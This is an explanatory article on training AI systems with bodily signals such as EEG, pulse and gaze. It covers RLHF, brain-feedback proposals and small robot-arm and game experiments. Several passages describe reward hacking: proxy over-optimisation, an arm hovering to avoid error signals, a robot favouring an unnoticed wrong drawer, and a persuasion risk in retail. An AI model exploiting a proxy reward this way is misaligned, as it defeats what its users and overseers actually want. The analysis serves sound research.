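# Training AI on bodily and emotional signals from people

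## What it means to train an AI on signals from the body

Training an AI on bodily signals means measuring people's bodies, brains, faces, voices or eyes and using the measurements to decide which of the system's behaviours to strengthen. The established alternative is to train on stated preferences. A person reads two answers from a chatbot and clicks the one they prefer, and the developers train on the clicks. Bodily signals don't require anyone to click. For example, a sensor records a person's pulse, and a decoder, a model that estimates a mental state from raw readings, converts the pulse into a stress score. The training procedure then treats the score as a grade for whatever the AI did just before.

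The idea came from the overlap of two fields. Engineers of brain-computer interfaces had long turned brain activity into commands, mostly for medical purposes such as steering a wheelchair. Researchers in interactive reinforcement learning had people teach software agents by praising or faulting their behaviour during training, usually by pressing a button. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, reviewed the overlap and sorted human feedback by its medium. Explicit feedback is a button press or a few plain words, implicit feedback comes through the face, posture or tone of voice, and intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals such as brain activity, heart rate or blood pressure. The term bodily signal covers both implicit and intrinsic feedback, since both can be recorded without asking the person anything.

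A company could give users of its conversational assistant wristbands that measure pulse and skin conductance, then train the assistant to give more of the replies that tend to come before a drop in measured stress and fewer of those that tend to come before a rise. The component technologies already exist. Site and Lipping (2026), in *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being*, survey studies in which wearable devices record pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement, and models estimate stress or mood from the recordings. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay on where reinforcement learning should go next, suggest a health assistant whose reward combines resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels.

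### Reward, policy and reward model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Formally, the policy is the probability of each action in each situation, which for a chatbot is the probability of each possible reply to a given message. In the wristband case, the reward goes up when measured stress goes down, and the policy is the assistant's way of answering.

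Rewards usually arrive over many steps, and the procedure maximises a weighted total of them:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Developers choose the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, because sensor data cannot determine it. With γ near 0, only the next reading counts, so an assistant that changes the subject whenever a user mentions an unpaid tax bill will score well. With γ near 1, next month's readings count almost as much as tonight's, so a reply that upsets the user tonight but gets the bill paid can score higher than one that avoids the subject.

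Much of the style of today's chatbots comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a message and an answer and outputs a number. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher scores. Developers use a reward model because people could not grade every answer generated during training.

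The fitting rests on a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out. For a message x and two answers, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the clicks. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A wristband differs here: it delivers a number for a single reply, with no second reply to compare.

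*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in the last step developers usually add a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. They need it because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which training raises the proxy score while the answers get worse. RLHF is now only part of the process, which Lambert says also includes supervised training on example answers and a newer method that bases its reward on tasks with checkable results.

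A bodily signal can enter this pipeline at two points. Developers can keep the comparisons and replace only the click, so that the answer a user read with the calmer pulse counts as the preferred one. Or they can drop the comparisons and use the decoded stress score directly as the reward. Either way, a wristband can score only replies that someone wearing it has read, whereas an ordinary reward model can score text that no human has seen. To train at scale, developers would have to fit another model that predicts from the text alone what the wristbands would have recorded, and that model's errors would add to the decoder's.

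Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, encountered this problem in a real system. Online workers questioned chatbots about Wikipedia topics while software used their webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking. The site logged gaze and mouse position about every tenth of a second. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, models that took only the text as input picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model with the gaze and mouse traces reached 64%. Its accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data and to 63% without gaze data, so the mouse data helped more. The benefit also depended on the kind of model, since adding the traces to one of the text models gave only 59%.

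The team then used the predictions to tune eight small language models. An AI judge found the largest improvement when the predictions came from mouse data without gaze. Adding the webcam gaze data cut that improvement by almost half, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noise. They also list as a limitation that each new round of training needs people to read the new answers. The training target was still the stated preference, because the traces were useful only as far as they predicted the click. The wristband company goes further and makes the signal itself the training target.

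### From event to reward

Several steps lie between something happening to a user and a change in the assistant, and an error can enter at each of them:

event → feeling → bodily change → sensor reading → decoder output → pooled signal → reward → change in the AI

Suppose the assistant tells a user that her flight is cancelled and offers her a seat on a later one. She feels alarm, then some relief. Her heart speeds up and she starts to sweat. The wristband detects the faster pulse by shining light into her skin, and its electrodes detect the sweat. The decoder converts both into a stress score, and the company's server combines her score with those of other users into one value, the pooled signal. The training procedure uses that value as the reward and adjusts the policy. The adjusted assistant words its next piece of bad news differently, and the process repeats with another user.

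For person i, the part of the chain that runs from feeling to decoder output fits in one line:

$$s_i = g_i(\text{feeling}, \text{exertion}, \text{context}) + \text{noise}$$

Here s_i is the decoder's output, scaled so that a higher number means less stress. The function g_i combines the effects of the person's body, the sensor and the decoder. It has a subscript because bodies differ, and two equally worried people may sweat different amounts. The formula includes exertion because climbing stairs raises the pulse, just as bad news can. Context covers other influences, such as coffee, medication and room temperature. Noise can come from a loose sensor strap.

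With n users, the pooled reward is

$$r = A(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

where A is the pooling rule. It might be an average or a median, and the choice determines how far one person's reading can move the total. Take a plain average over three users with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which gives a reward of about 0.63. The first user climbs some stairs and her score drops to 0.3. The reward falls to 0.5, although nobody feels any worse and the assistant has done nothing different. With thousands of users such accidents mostly cancel out, provided that they have no connection with what the assistant does. An assistant that sends people out for a run breaks that condition.

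Developers train the decoder to infer feelings from sensor readings by giving it examples. Site and Lipping describe a procedure in which people wearing sensors watch film clips or go through a stress test, then fill in questionnaires about how they felt. A model learns to predict the questionnaire answers from the readings. The public datasets in their survey average about 30 participants, mostly between 20 and 40 years old. A stress score from a wristband therefore still depends on self-reports, but these came from other people at an earlier time, usually in a laboratory. Experiments are needed to establish how accurate the resulting decoders are.

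Neither formula includes welfare, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person. The chain starts from a feeling, so the reward can track welfare only to the extent that feelings do.

### What the sensors measure

Researchers who decode feelings commonly place them on two axes, following the psychologist James Russell. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and arousal is how activated the body is. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while boredom is low in arousal and mildly unpleasant. Stress is high in arousal and low in valence. A stress decoder that detected only arousal would therefore give a bored user the same score as a contented one, and would penalize an assistant for making somebody laugh.

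The main signals differ in what they physically measure and how soon they change after an event. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) maps fNIRS readings to an AI agent's performance. The EEG timings below come from Poole and Lee. The other timings are rough physiological values that vary with the person and the equipment.

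| Signal | What it physically measures | How quickly it responds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Electrical activity of the heart, or pulses of blood under the skin | Within a few seconds |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between successive beats | Needs roughly one to five minutes of data |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current crosses the skin, which depends on sweat | About one to five seconds |
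| EEG | Voltage at the scalp from many nerve cells active together | Milliseconds; responses to a noticed error peak at about 80–500 ms |
| fNIRS | Oxygen in the blood of the brain's outer layer | Peaks after about five seconds or more |
| Facial expression | Movement of the face on camera, or voltage from its muscles | Under a second |
| Voice | Sound pressure, summarised as pitch, loudness and tempo | A second or more of speech |
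| Gaze | Direction of the eyes | About a fifth of a second per shift; longer for reading patterns |

A signal's speed matters because the training procedure has to attribute each reading to something the AI did. Even button presses lag behind events. Poole and Lee describe a method called COACH that allows for a typical human delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds by crediting the feedback to earlier actions. An error response in the EEG can be traced to a single wrong move by a robot. Heart rate variability measured over five minutes may span ten messages from the assistant and an unrelated phone call, so a wristband company that relied on it could only reward or punish the conversation as a whole.

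### Uses that are not training

Training an AI on a bodily signal means using the signal to change its policy. The assistant might shorten its reply when the wristband shows strain and go back to its old habits the next day, which is adaptation without training. Poole and Lee's review describes two experiments that used the same kind of brain response, but only the second used it for training. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues detected error responses in the EEG of a person watching a robot and used them to correct the robot's choice on the spot. Chavarriaga and Millán used error responses to lower the probability of the action that had provoked them, so the agent took that action less often afterwards.

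Monitoring leaves the decision to a person. Site and Lipping propose a display that shows performers how an audience's bodies react from scene to scene, and they expect similar tools to help people notice their own stress. Evaluation uses signals to judge a finished system, as when the company gives two versions of its assistant to two groups of users and compares the readings. Repeated evaluation can become training. If the company releases the version with the calmer users, builds two variants of it and repeats the comparison every month, its staff are doing slowly and by hand what a reinforcement-learning procedure does automatically. The signal is training the AI if it selects the AI's future behaviour, by whatever route. A fault in the signal then shapes the AI itself, rather than just misleading the person who looks at a monitor.

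### Involuntary signals and reports of pain

Silver and Sutton's examples of reward include a user's report of how bad a headache is, along with heart rate and sleep. They group these together because each measures a consequence of what the assistant did, unlike an expert's advance opinion of a treatment. But self-reports and bodily signals are different kinds of evidence about feelings. A person who reports pain does so knowingly and by choice, and can understate or exaggerate it. A wristband records her pulse whether or not she wants it to, though people have some control over bodily signals, since they can compose their faces and change their heartbeat by breathing slowly. A report of pain also differs from a stated preference because it describes how someone feels without ranking options. A patient may report more pain under a treatment that she prefers.

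Surgery is the clearest case of a signal without a report. In *Emerging Digital Technologies in Chronic Pain Measurement and Management*, Kao describes a finger probe, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, that combines heart rate, skin moisture, temperature and movement into a score from 0 to 100, calibrated to each patient. The probe measures nociception, the nervous system's response to actual or threatened tissue damage. General anaesthesia is meant to prevent patients from experiencing pain even when nociception occurs, and an unconscious patient cannot say whether the score matches anything she feels. Conversely, a person with a headache can have severe pain and an unremarkable pulse, in which case the person's report may be the only evidence of the pain.

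The wristband company will eventually have a user who says she is fine while her score indicates stress, and it will have to decide which of the two goes into the reward. Silver and Sutton sketch a design in which a neural network combines the measured signals into a reward based on the user's goal, and the user's reports of satisfaction are used to correct the network. The AI would then learn day to day from signals such as heart rate, but the user's reports would determine whether it was learning the right thing.

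## Why some researchers want to replace stated preferences with bodily signals

Silver and Sutton would let sensors supply much of an assistant's reward and use people's reports to correct it. Other researchers give the body more authority than that. Their proposals draw on a shared argument, which in its strongest form runs as follows:

1. Stated preferences are expensive to collect and sparse, and the people who give them often misjudge what an action will lead to.
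2. Bodily signals are continuous, and people control them only in part.
3. Bodily signals register what an action did to a person, whereas a stated preference may register only what she expected of it.
4. Developers should train AI to have good effects on people, even where these differ from what people say they want.
5. Developers should therefore use bodily signals to correct stated preferences, or to replace them.

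Researchers can study empirically how much effort a click takes, how far people control their pulse and what a pulse indicates, but whether an AI should serve people's good or their expressed wishes is an ethical question. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly divide the problem of aligning AI into a normative part (which values the system should have) and a technical part (how to make it act on them). They observe that technical proposals often assume human preferences are the answer to the normative part. Letting pulse readings overrule clicks changes the system's values, though an engineer may regard it as only a technical change.

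### The trouble with asking people

Human feedback is a slow and expensive step in training a chatbot. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026), a theoretical paper from a Swiss neurotechnology company, describes it as a growing bottleneck and notes that giving ratings takes a lot of mental effort. NEURO-LOOP, a framework for teaching software agents through brain signals, is also meant to spare people work. Sinapov and his co-authors at Tufts University object that, with existing methods of learning from unspoken feedback, people are often still told to teach the agent through unnatural expressions or gestures. Zander Labs' *Passive BCIs for Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar case for adding brain signals to RLHF, though the company develops brain-computer interfaces and so has an interest in the conclusion.

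A click also conveys little information. Choosing between two answers yields at most one bit, even if each answer is 500 words long, and it cannot show which sentence annoyed the reader. An EEG headset that samples 250 times a second records 15,000 readings per electrode in a minute of reading. Most of this data is noise, so the number of readings exaggerates the advantage. But developers could in principle match a clear response to the sentence that provoked it, and Donoso suggests tracking the reader's eyes to do this.

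In their essay, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton make the more ambitious complaint that people are poor judges of consequences. They say that language models typically learn from human prejudgement. For example, an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice is good before anyone has followed it, so the assistant cannot discover a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. An AI trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago, they suggest, might have reasoned about physical problems in theistic terms, and further training on the same answers would not have helped.

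Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the environment and measure the results of the AI's actions. Besides the health assistant, their examples include a language tutor that learns from its student's exam results and a system that designs materials and learns from their tensile strength. They list 23 quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, hunger, carbon-related "climate metrics" and the number of likes. "Pleasure/pain" has no special status on the list and appears between income and economic indicators.

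These researchers cite AlphaProof as evidence that AI can get past the ceiling. This DeepMind system started from around 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a formal proving system. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the comparison makes bodily signals seem more reliable than they are. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas a slower resting pulse may result from good fitness advice or a new prescription for beta blockers.

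The contrast between prejudgement and grounding is mainly about timing, and it cuts across the contrast between words and physiology. Silver and Sutton count a report of how a cake tasted as grounded, just like a report of a headache, since the person has already experienced the result. A brain signal, on the other hand, can express a prejudgement:

| | The person speaks or chooses | A sensor takes a measurement |
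|---|---|---|
| Before the consequences | An expert picks the better of two fitness plans | Electrodes detect an error response as a robot reaches for the wrong object |
| After the consequences | A user reports how tired the exercise left her | A wristband records her resting heart rate a month later |

Akinola, Wang and colleagues use the brain's error response to guide robot learning. They justify this by saying that humans are good at assessing and predicting the consequences of actions, which is close to the opposite of Silver and Sutton's premise. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, 2025) found that such responses sped up the training of a robot arm. They are therefore useful, but they record an onlooker's judgment of the robot rather than any effect on the onlooker's own life.

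A developer who accepts Silver and Sutton's argument could therefore ask users a week later how the advice turned out, without using sensors. The case for sensors also depends on the claim that bodily signals provide information that even well-timed questions don't.

### What a body might add

Donoso states that claim using two functions of time. B(t) is a person's brain activity, and A(t) is her observable actions, including everything she says, writes or clicks. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t), as a shadow is a projection of an object. Scanners and electrodes capture only an approximation of B(t), written B\*(t). Donoso hypothesises that B\*(t) still contains information that A(t) lacks, such as how confident a rater was, how much effort the judgement took and which alternatives she considered.

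The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, appears to encode the value of very different goods on a common scale. The brain also does some valuation without any voluntary action or intent, which in Donoso's view gives brain data a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. "Objectivity" overstates the advantage. An involuntary response isn't affected by politeness or the habit of clicking the left-hand answer to finish, but it can still be a response to the wrong thing, such as a door slamming while the rater is reading. Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward.

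He also says brain data would be worth having when it becomes cheaper to collect than behavioural data, or when behaviour cannot reveal the information. Neither condition clearly applies to an ordinary comparison between two chatbot answers. He thinks adding an EEG headset to a session in which people are already rating answers should raise the cost only slightly. A brain scanner provides more complete data, but the rater has to lie still inside it.

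### Signals as a supplement

The most modest conclusion is that bodily signals should add to stated preferences. Donoso holds this view explicitly and calls brain data "a complement, rather than a replacement". His method, reinforcement learning from human brain, changes the usual RLHF objective by one term:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

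x is the user's message and y is the model's answer. The reward model's score r comes from stated preferences. B is a number that a decoder extracts from brain activity related to valuation, and α sets its weight. The last term is the usual penalty, where D measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from its starting point π_ref and β controls the penalty's strength. As with the wristbands, a second model would usually have to predict B for answers that nobody has read. Donoso would also consider measuring heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity.

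A brain score meant to complement stated preferences ends up replacing them if a developer keeps raising its weight, α, even though the reward-model score stays in the formula. Suppose one answer has a reward-model score of 2.0 and a brain score of 0.1, while another has 1.6 and 0.7. Ignoring the penalty, the totals are 2.05 and 1.95 when α is 0.5, so training favours the answer people said they preferred. When α is 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so training favours the other answer. The order flips when α passes two-thirds.

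Some of Donoso's other suggestions avoid this conflict. Developers could use brain signals of confidence to decide how much weight to give a rating, or signals of surprise to choose which answers need more ratings. The person's choice would still determine which answer wins. Donoso offers all of this as a framework and doesn't test it.

*Building Emotional Intelligence into Digital Therapy AI Agents through Neurofeedback* (Nallaperuma-Herzberg, Balse and colleagues, 2026) describes a therapy program that also combines the two kinds of evidence, estimating the client's state from neurofeedback and the sentiment of her writing. A planner trained by reinforcement learning picks a therapeutic step, and a language model puts it into words. Bodily signals could be useful here because clients may find it hard to say how they feel, or may not want to.

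The claim that bodily signals should supplement stated preferences needs little ethical support. Someone who thinks an AI should do exactly what people prefer can accept it, as long as the signals help predict those preferences. The gaze and mouse experiment by Chang and colleagues used signals in this way.

### Signals as a substitute

A stronger proposal replaces clicks with bodily signals in routine training, though its versions have quite different aims. In one experimental set-up, annotators wear EEG equipment while they read, and a model infers from the recordings which text they would have preferred. The aim is still to learn preferences, but with less work for annotators. Another version serves people who cannot reliably type or speak, such as some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A decoder that estimates satisfaction from EEG may be their only quick way to tell an image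 generator that its picture is wrong. The ethical objection that signals override a person's choice has less force when that person has no practical way to express one.

Reinforcement Learning from Brain Feedback (RLbF), a framework from 2026, gives the signal a larger role. Its starting point is that RLHF teaches a language model what to say but not how the words affect a listener as she takes them in. RLbF treats conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when important facts are hidden. The hidden fact is the listener's state of mind, and EEG provides noisy evidence of it. (The framework is unrelated to the RLBF of Gallitto, Hoffschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms*, a neuroscience method that uses brain scans to search for stimuli.)

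The RLbF reward combines prediction accuracy, "cognitive resonance" with the listener, and the application's objectives. Developers first fine-tune the language model on examples, then calibrate the models that predict cognitive states from EEG, and finally run reinforcement learning with this reward. They hope the trained model will keep its communication skills with users who don't wear a headset. They also expect conversations with users who do to yield data for better decoders.

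So far RLbF consists of a design, a proof-of-concept platform called Isaac and an initial plan for evaluation, so the lasting benefit is a hypothesis. The application's objectives might be test results in a tutoring product but purchases in a shop, where a model rewarded for its effect on the listener's brain could get better at selling her things. The designers raise the boundary between empathic and persuasive computing as an ethical question.

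Silver and Sutton's proposal replaces stated preferences at only one level, since the user still chooses the goal and her reports of satisfaction still correct the reward. They say that such an AI could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, though they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Steven Byrnes, in a reply titled *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future systems may well be reinforcement-learning agents but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them care about human welfare. The research programme has moved ahead regardless, and Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. The web article *Era of Experience* (2026) gives its reported seed funding as about one billion dollars.

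Companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether any of them uses bodily signals as reward. The nearest case may be Hume AI, which sells a voice assistant that responds to the user's tone of voice. The company has said in its product documentation that it trained the assistant on human reactions to favour expressions such as happiness and satisfaction. By that description, vocal expression plays some part in the training target, but the company does not specify there how large a part, or whether the reactions came from customers or paid participants. Arctop, a company that decodes EEG from headphones and other wearables, sells software that others could use for such training. Its chief executive told Carter (2026), in *Arctop and the Intelligence Layer for Brain Data*, that the software detects whether a person is focused, bored, stressed, learning or confused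 and passes this information to an app. The developer of a tutoring app could use that output to adapt a lesson, for example by pausing it, or to train the tutor.

Developers usually train the decoder that interprets bodily signals on self-reports, so replacing stated preferences still involves asking people questions. The replacement is therefore useful only if a decoder calibrated on a limited number of questions stays accurate in the many situations where no one asks.

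### Signals as the definition of the good

The strongest of the three claims is about what is good for people, while the other two are about evidence. The serious candidate for that good is valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and sensor readings are a way to observe it. Some writers on AI alignment have tried to derive human values from valence alone.

They rely on work by philosophers and psychologists, in particular Peter Carruthers. He argues that valence is a single natural kind that underlies pains and pleasures of every sort and gives the brain a common currency for decisions. Part of the evidence is pharmacological: the painkiller in Tylenol reduces physical pain, the pain of social rejection and also pleasure. Carruthers takes valence to represent value, so that a pain presents something as bad in roughly the way that sight presents something as red. The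 alignment proposal reverses the order and holds that the brain constructs values out of valence. For a person who perceives the world to be in state x, it can take this form:

$$\pi(x) = f\big(v_1(x), \dots, v_k(x)\big), \qquad x \preceq y \iff \pi(x) \le \pi(y)$$

Each function v represents a control system in the brain, perhaps one for hunger and another for fear, and assigns a state a positive or negative number. The function f combines these numbers into a total, and the person values state y at least as much as state x if y's total is at least as high. If f were a simple sum, a job abroad that scored +3 for status and −2 for loneliness would total +1, so she would value it more than staying at home, which scores 0. Aligning an AI with her would then mean making it rank states as her brain does.

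Valence appeals to some researchers because it is in principle observable. Inferring values from behaviour requires assumptions about which actions were mistakes, and a good enough theory of the brain might reduce the need for those assumptions. The proposal depends on future advances in neuroscience, as its proponents acknowledge. Its formula is also heavily idealised, since it ranks every possible state of the world, which no brain could do, and describes values at a single moment. For example, a person may refuse heroin because the prospect repels her now, even though her valence would be very high after the injection. The formula could therefore give different rankings before and after the dose, and something other than valence has to determine which one the AI should follow. Hedonists, who hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, would need to answer the same question.

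Some neuroscientists interested in AI safety would go further and infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning processes act to reduce. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* describes the equivalent reward function in an animal, which would contain innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Knowing these drives could help explain where human preferences come from. But building them into a machine would give it drives like a person's, which is different from training it to improve people's lives. A drive to eat, for example, would not by itself lead a machine to feed anyone else.

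The embodied value problem extends the question from feelings to the whole body. Alignment researchers look for human values in what people say and choose, both of which the brain controls. But the body also keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity within limited ranges, mostly without the person's awareness. Advocates of embodied values treat these ranges as the body's revealed preferences, an economics term for preferences inferred from what someone does. They note that the brain makes up about 2% of body weight and ask how well an AI aligned with it alone would serve the other 98%. The figure is rhetorically effective but barely relevant, because kidneys have no experiences and weight is a poor guide to moral importance.

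The best example these researchers give is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash but can still choose how to crash. Knowing that the passenger wants to survive doesn't settle whether to protect her knees or her hands, so the car's designers need detailed knowledge of injuries. But a dancer would protect her knees first, and a professor would protect the hands he types with. Those priorities come from their plans for their lives, while facts about the body show what each crash would do to them.

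Treating the body's normal ranges as values leads to odd results. The body raises its own temperature during a fever to defend against infection, so an assistant rewarded for keeping users at 37°C would learn to recommend suppressing the fever. Evolution also shaped bodies to reproduce, but people who use contraception have decided against that goal. These cases don't undermine the weaker argument that an AI that affects people's health should monitor bodily variables because people neither feel nor report some harms. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a questionnaire or even a perfect measure of valence would miss it, but a blood pressure cuff would detect it.

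## What experiments with bodily feedback have achieved

The published experiments have much smaller aims than deriving human values from the brain. Most test whether brain activity can be used to alert a robot to its mistakes or to show which of two texts a reader would choose. Each study below had between five and about fifty participants, except one that recruited online workers, and recording sessions usually lasted minutes. Researchers trained an AI on the signal in some studies and only decoded it in others, and a decoder that beats chance may still be too weak to train an AI.

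### The brain's response to a mistake

When a person notices a mistake, the voltage at her scalp dips briefly. Neuroscientists call this dip an error-related potential and trace it largely to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The mistake can be her own or a machine's, and she may see, hear or feel it. Roboticists like the signal because it comes quickly and without effort, but she must be paying attention and know what the machine was supposed to do. A single dip is also small compared with the brain's other activity, so a decoder can only estimate the probability that it occurred.

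The simplest way to turn that probability into a reward is a subtraction:

$$r = 1 - p$$

The robot's last movement gets a reward of 0.2 if the decoder estimates the probability of an error response at 0.8, and a reward of 0.9 if it estimates the probability at 0.1. The training procedure multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to any reward from the task.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm using feedback decoded from people's EEG. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG came from twelve people whom another team had recorded earlier as they watched a real robot do unexpected things. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings as though the twelve were reacting to the simulated arm,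 which none of them had seen. The decoder for each person was trained on recordings from the other eleven, and for most people it was right between 70% and 90% of the time.

The team compared three rewards. A sparse reward gave points only for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions. A dense reward also gave the arm points for staying close to an ideal path that engineers had worked out in advance. The EEG reward used decoded brain responses in place of the engineers' path. In the last third of training, arms trained with the sparse reward never succeeded, while those trained with the EEG reward succeeded 39% of the time and those trained with the dense reward 54%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 40 percentage points for both the EEG and dense rewards.

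Brain responses could therefore replace some of the engineers' work, but not all of it. The arms trained on EEG also took less direct routes than those trained with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues say this is because people like a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if the route is longer. That may be true, but nobody who supplied the EEG judged the routes, so the experiment can't show whether the detours reflected that preference or were just clumsy.

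In a follow-up with the same recordings and a seven-jointed arm, Kim changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a likely error cost the arm something and an uncertain reading counted for almost nothing. Training also lasted longer, and the arm now sometimes learned the task without any EEG. The study varied the weight on the brain signal:

| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Mean collisions |
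|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Giving the EEG signal a moderate weight improved the arm's performance, but a heavy weight made it worse than using no EEG. Kim attributes this to noise in the EEG, which a heavy weight amplifies, and suggests that the noise made the arm overcautious. The reward formula could produce the same behaviour without any noise, since an arm that hovers safely above the table provokes few error responses and can keep collecting positive reward. Kim also says that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but the figures don't support this. The arm had more collisions with two of the three lightest weights than with no EEG, and the standard deviations, between 9 and 16, are far larger than any of the differences.

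In the first robot study, the pattern was the opposite, and the heaviest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. The findings don't really contradict each other, because the tasks, formulas and training times differed. But the difference in results means a developer can't take the right weight from one published study and use it on another robot.

### Earlier work with games

Much of this approach existed by 2020. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of five people as they watched a software agent play three simple games on a grid, in which it moved a cursor to a target, caught a falling egg, or found its way through a maze. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and recording each game took less than 15 minutes per person.

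The first method penalised the agent whenever the decoder detected an error response, at every step of training. It sped up learning but needed about 2,070 judgements per person in the maze, or 52 minutes of unbroken watching at the recorded pace. The team then tried collecting the responses beforehand. People watched 20 sample games, a model learned from their decoded responses which moves they would approve of, and the agent trained on the model's predictions. This took about 506 judgements, or under 13 minutes of watching, and Xu and colleagues report that training went up to 2.25 times as fast as without EEG. The weight on the predictions shrank to about a third of its initial value after 80 games, so the agent relied increasingly on winning.

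The team also tested whether a decoder trained on one game works on another. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move. Random guessing would score 0.5. When tested on the maze, decoders trained on the maze itself scored 0.89, those trained on the egg game scored 0.81, and those trained on the cursor game scored 0.69. Transfer matters because training a decoder requires examples of known mistakes, and a developer who already knew every mistake in the new task would have little need for the brain signal.

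Xu and colleagues argue that brain responses are also more accurate than button presses. They had online workers label the moves of a maze agent by hand, and excluded those who responded to fewer than half the moves. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the remaining workers correctly labelled 74% of correct moves and 53% of wrong ones. When it moved every half second, they caught only 22% of the wrong moves. EEG decoding for twelve people averaged 70% accuracy for correct moves and 73% for wrong ones. The comparison probably favours the EEG, since its subjects sat in a laboratory with electrodes on their heads, while the workers were at home being paid for a quick task. But it is good evidence that clicking becomes very unreliable when a machine acts twice a second.

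### How much a noisy decoder costs

It may seem surprising that a decoder that is wrong 30% of the time can train anything. Suppose a good action deserves a reward of 1 and a bad one deserves 0, and the decoder is right with probability q whichever action it judges. Over many readings, good actions earn q on average and bad actions earn 1 − q. The average gap between them is

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

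At 70% accuracy, the measured difference between good and bad actions shrinks to 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, or 40%, of its true size. Good actions still score higher on average, but the agent needs more readings to distinguish the difference from chance. The last column below gives the approximate number of readings of each action needed for the difference to reach three times its standard error.

| Decoder accuracy | Average gap, as a share of the true gap | Readings needed of each action |
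|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 8 |
| 70% | 40% | 24 |
| 60% | 20% | 108 |
| 55% | 10% | 446 |

At 70% accuracy, multiplying the reward by 2.5 would restore the gap but also amplify the noise by the same factor, so only more data helps. A mediocre decoder can be enough for a simulated arm that makes hundreds of thousands of movements, but a person who talks to an assistant for ten minutes a day can't provide the 446 readings needed for each kind of reply.

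More data corrects for the decoder's errors only if those errors don't depend on the action. For example, a household robot might put away medicine while its owner watches. When it puts the bottle in the right drawer, the decoder falsely reports an error 30% of the time, so the average reward is 0.7. When it slams the bottle down, the decoder reports an error 80% of the time, and the average reward is 0.2. But when it quietly uses the wrong drawer, the owner rarely notices, so the decoder reports an error only 20% of the time and the average reward is 0.8, higher than for the right drawer. More readings would only make the robot more likely to settle on the wrong drawer. Recruiting more people would help only if some of them noticed mistakes that others missed.

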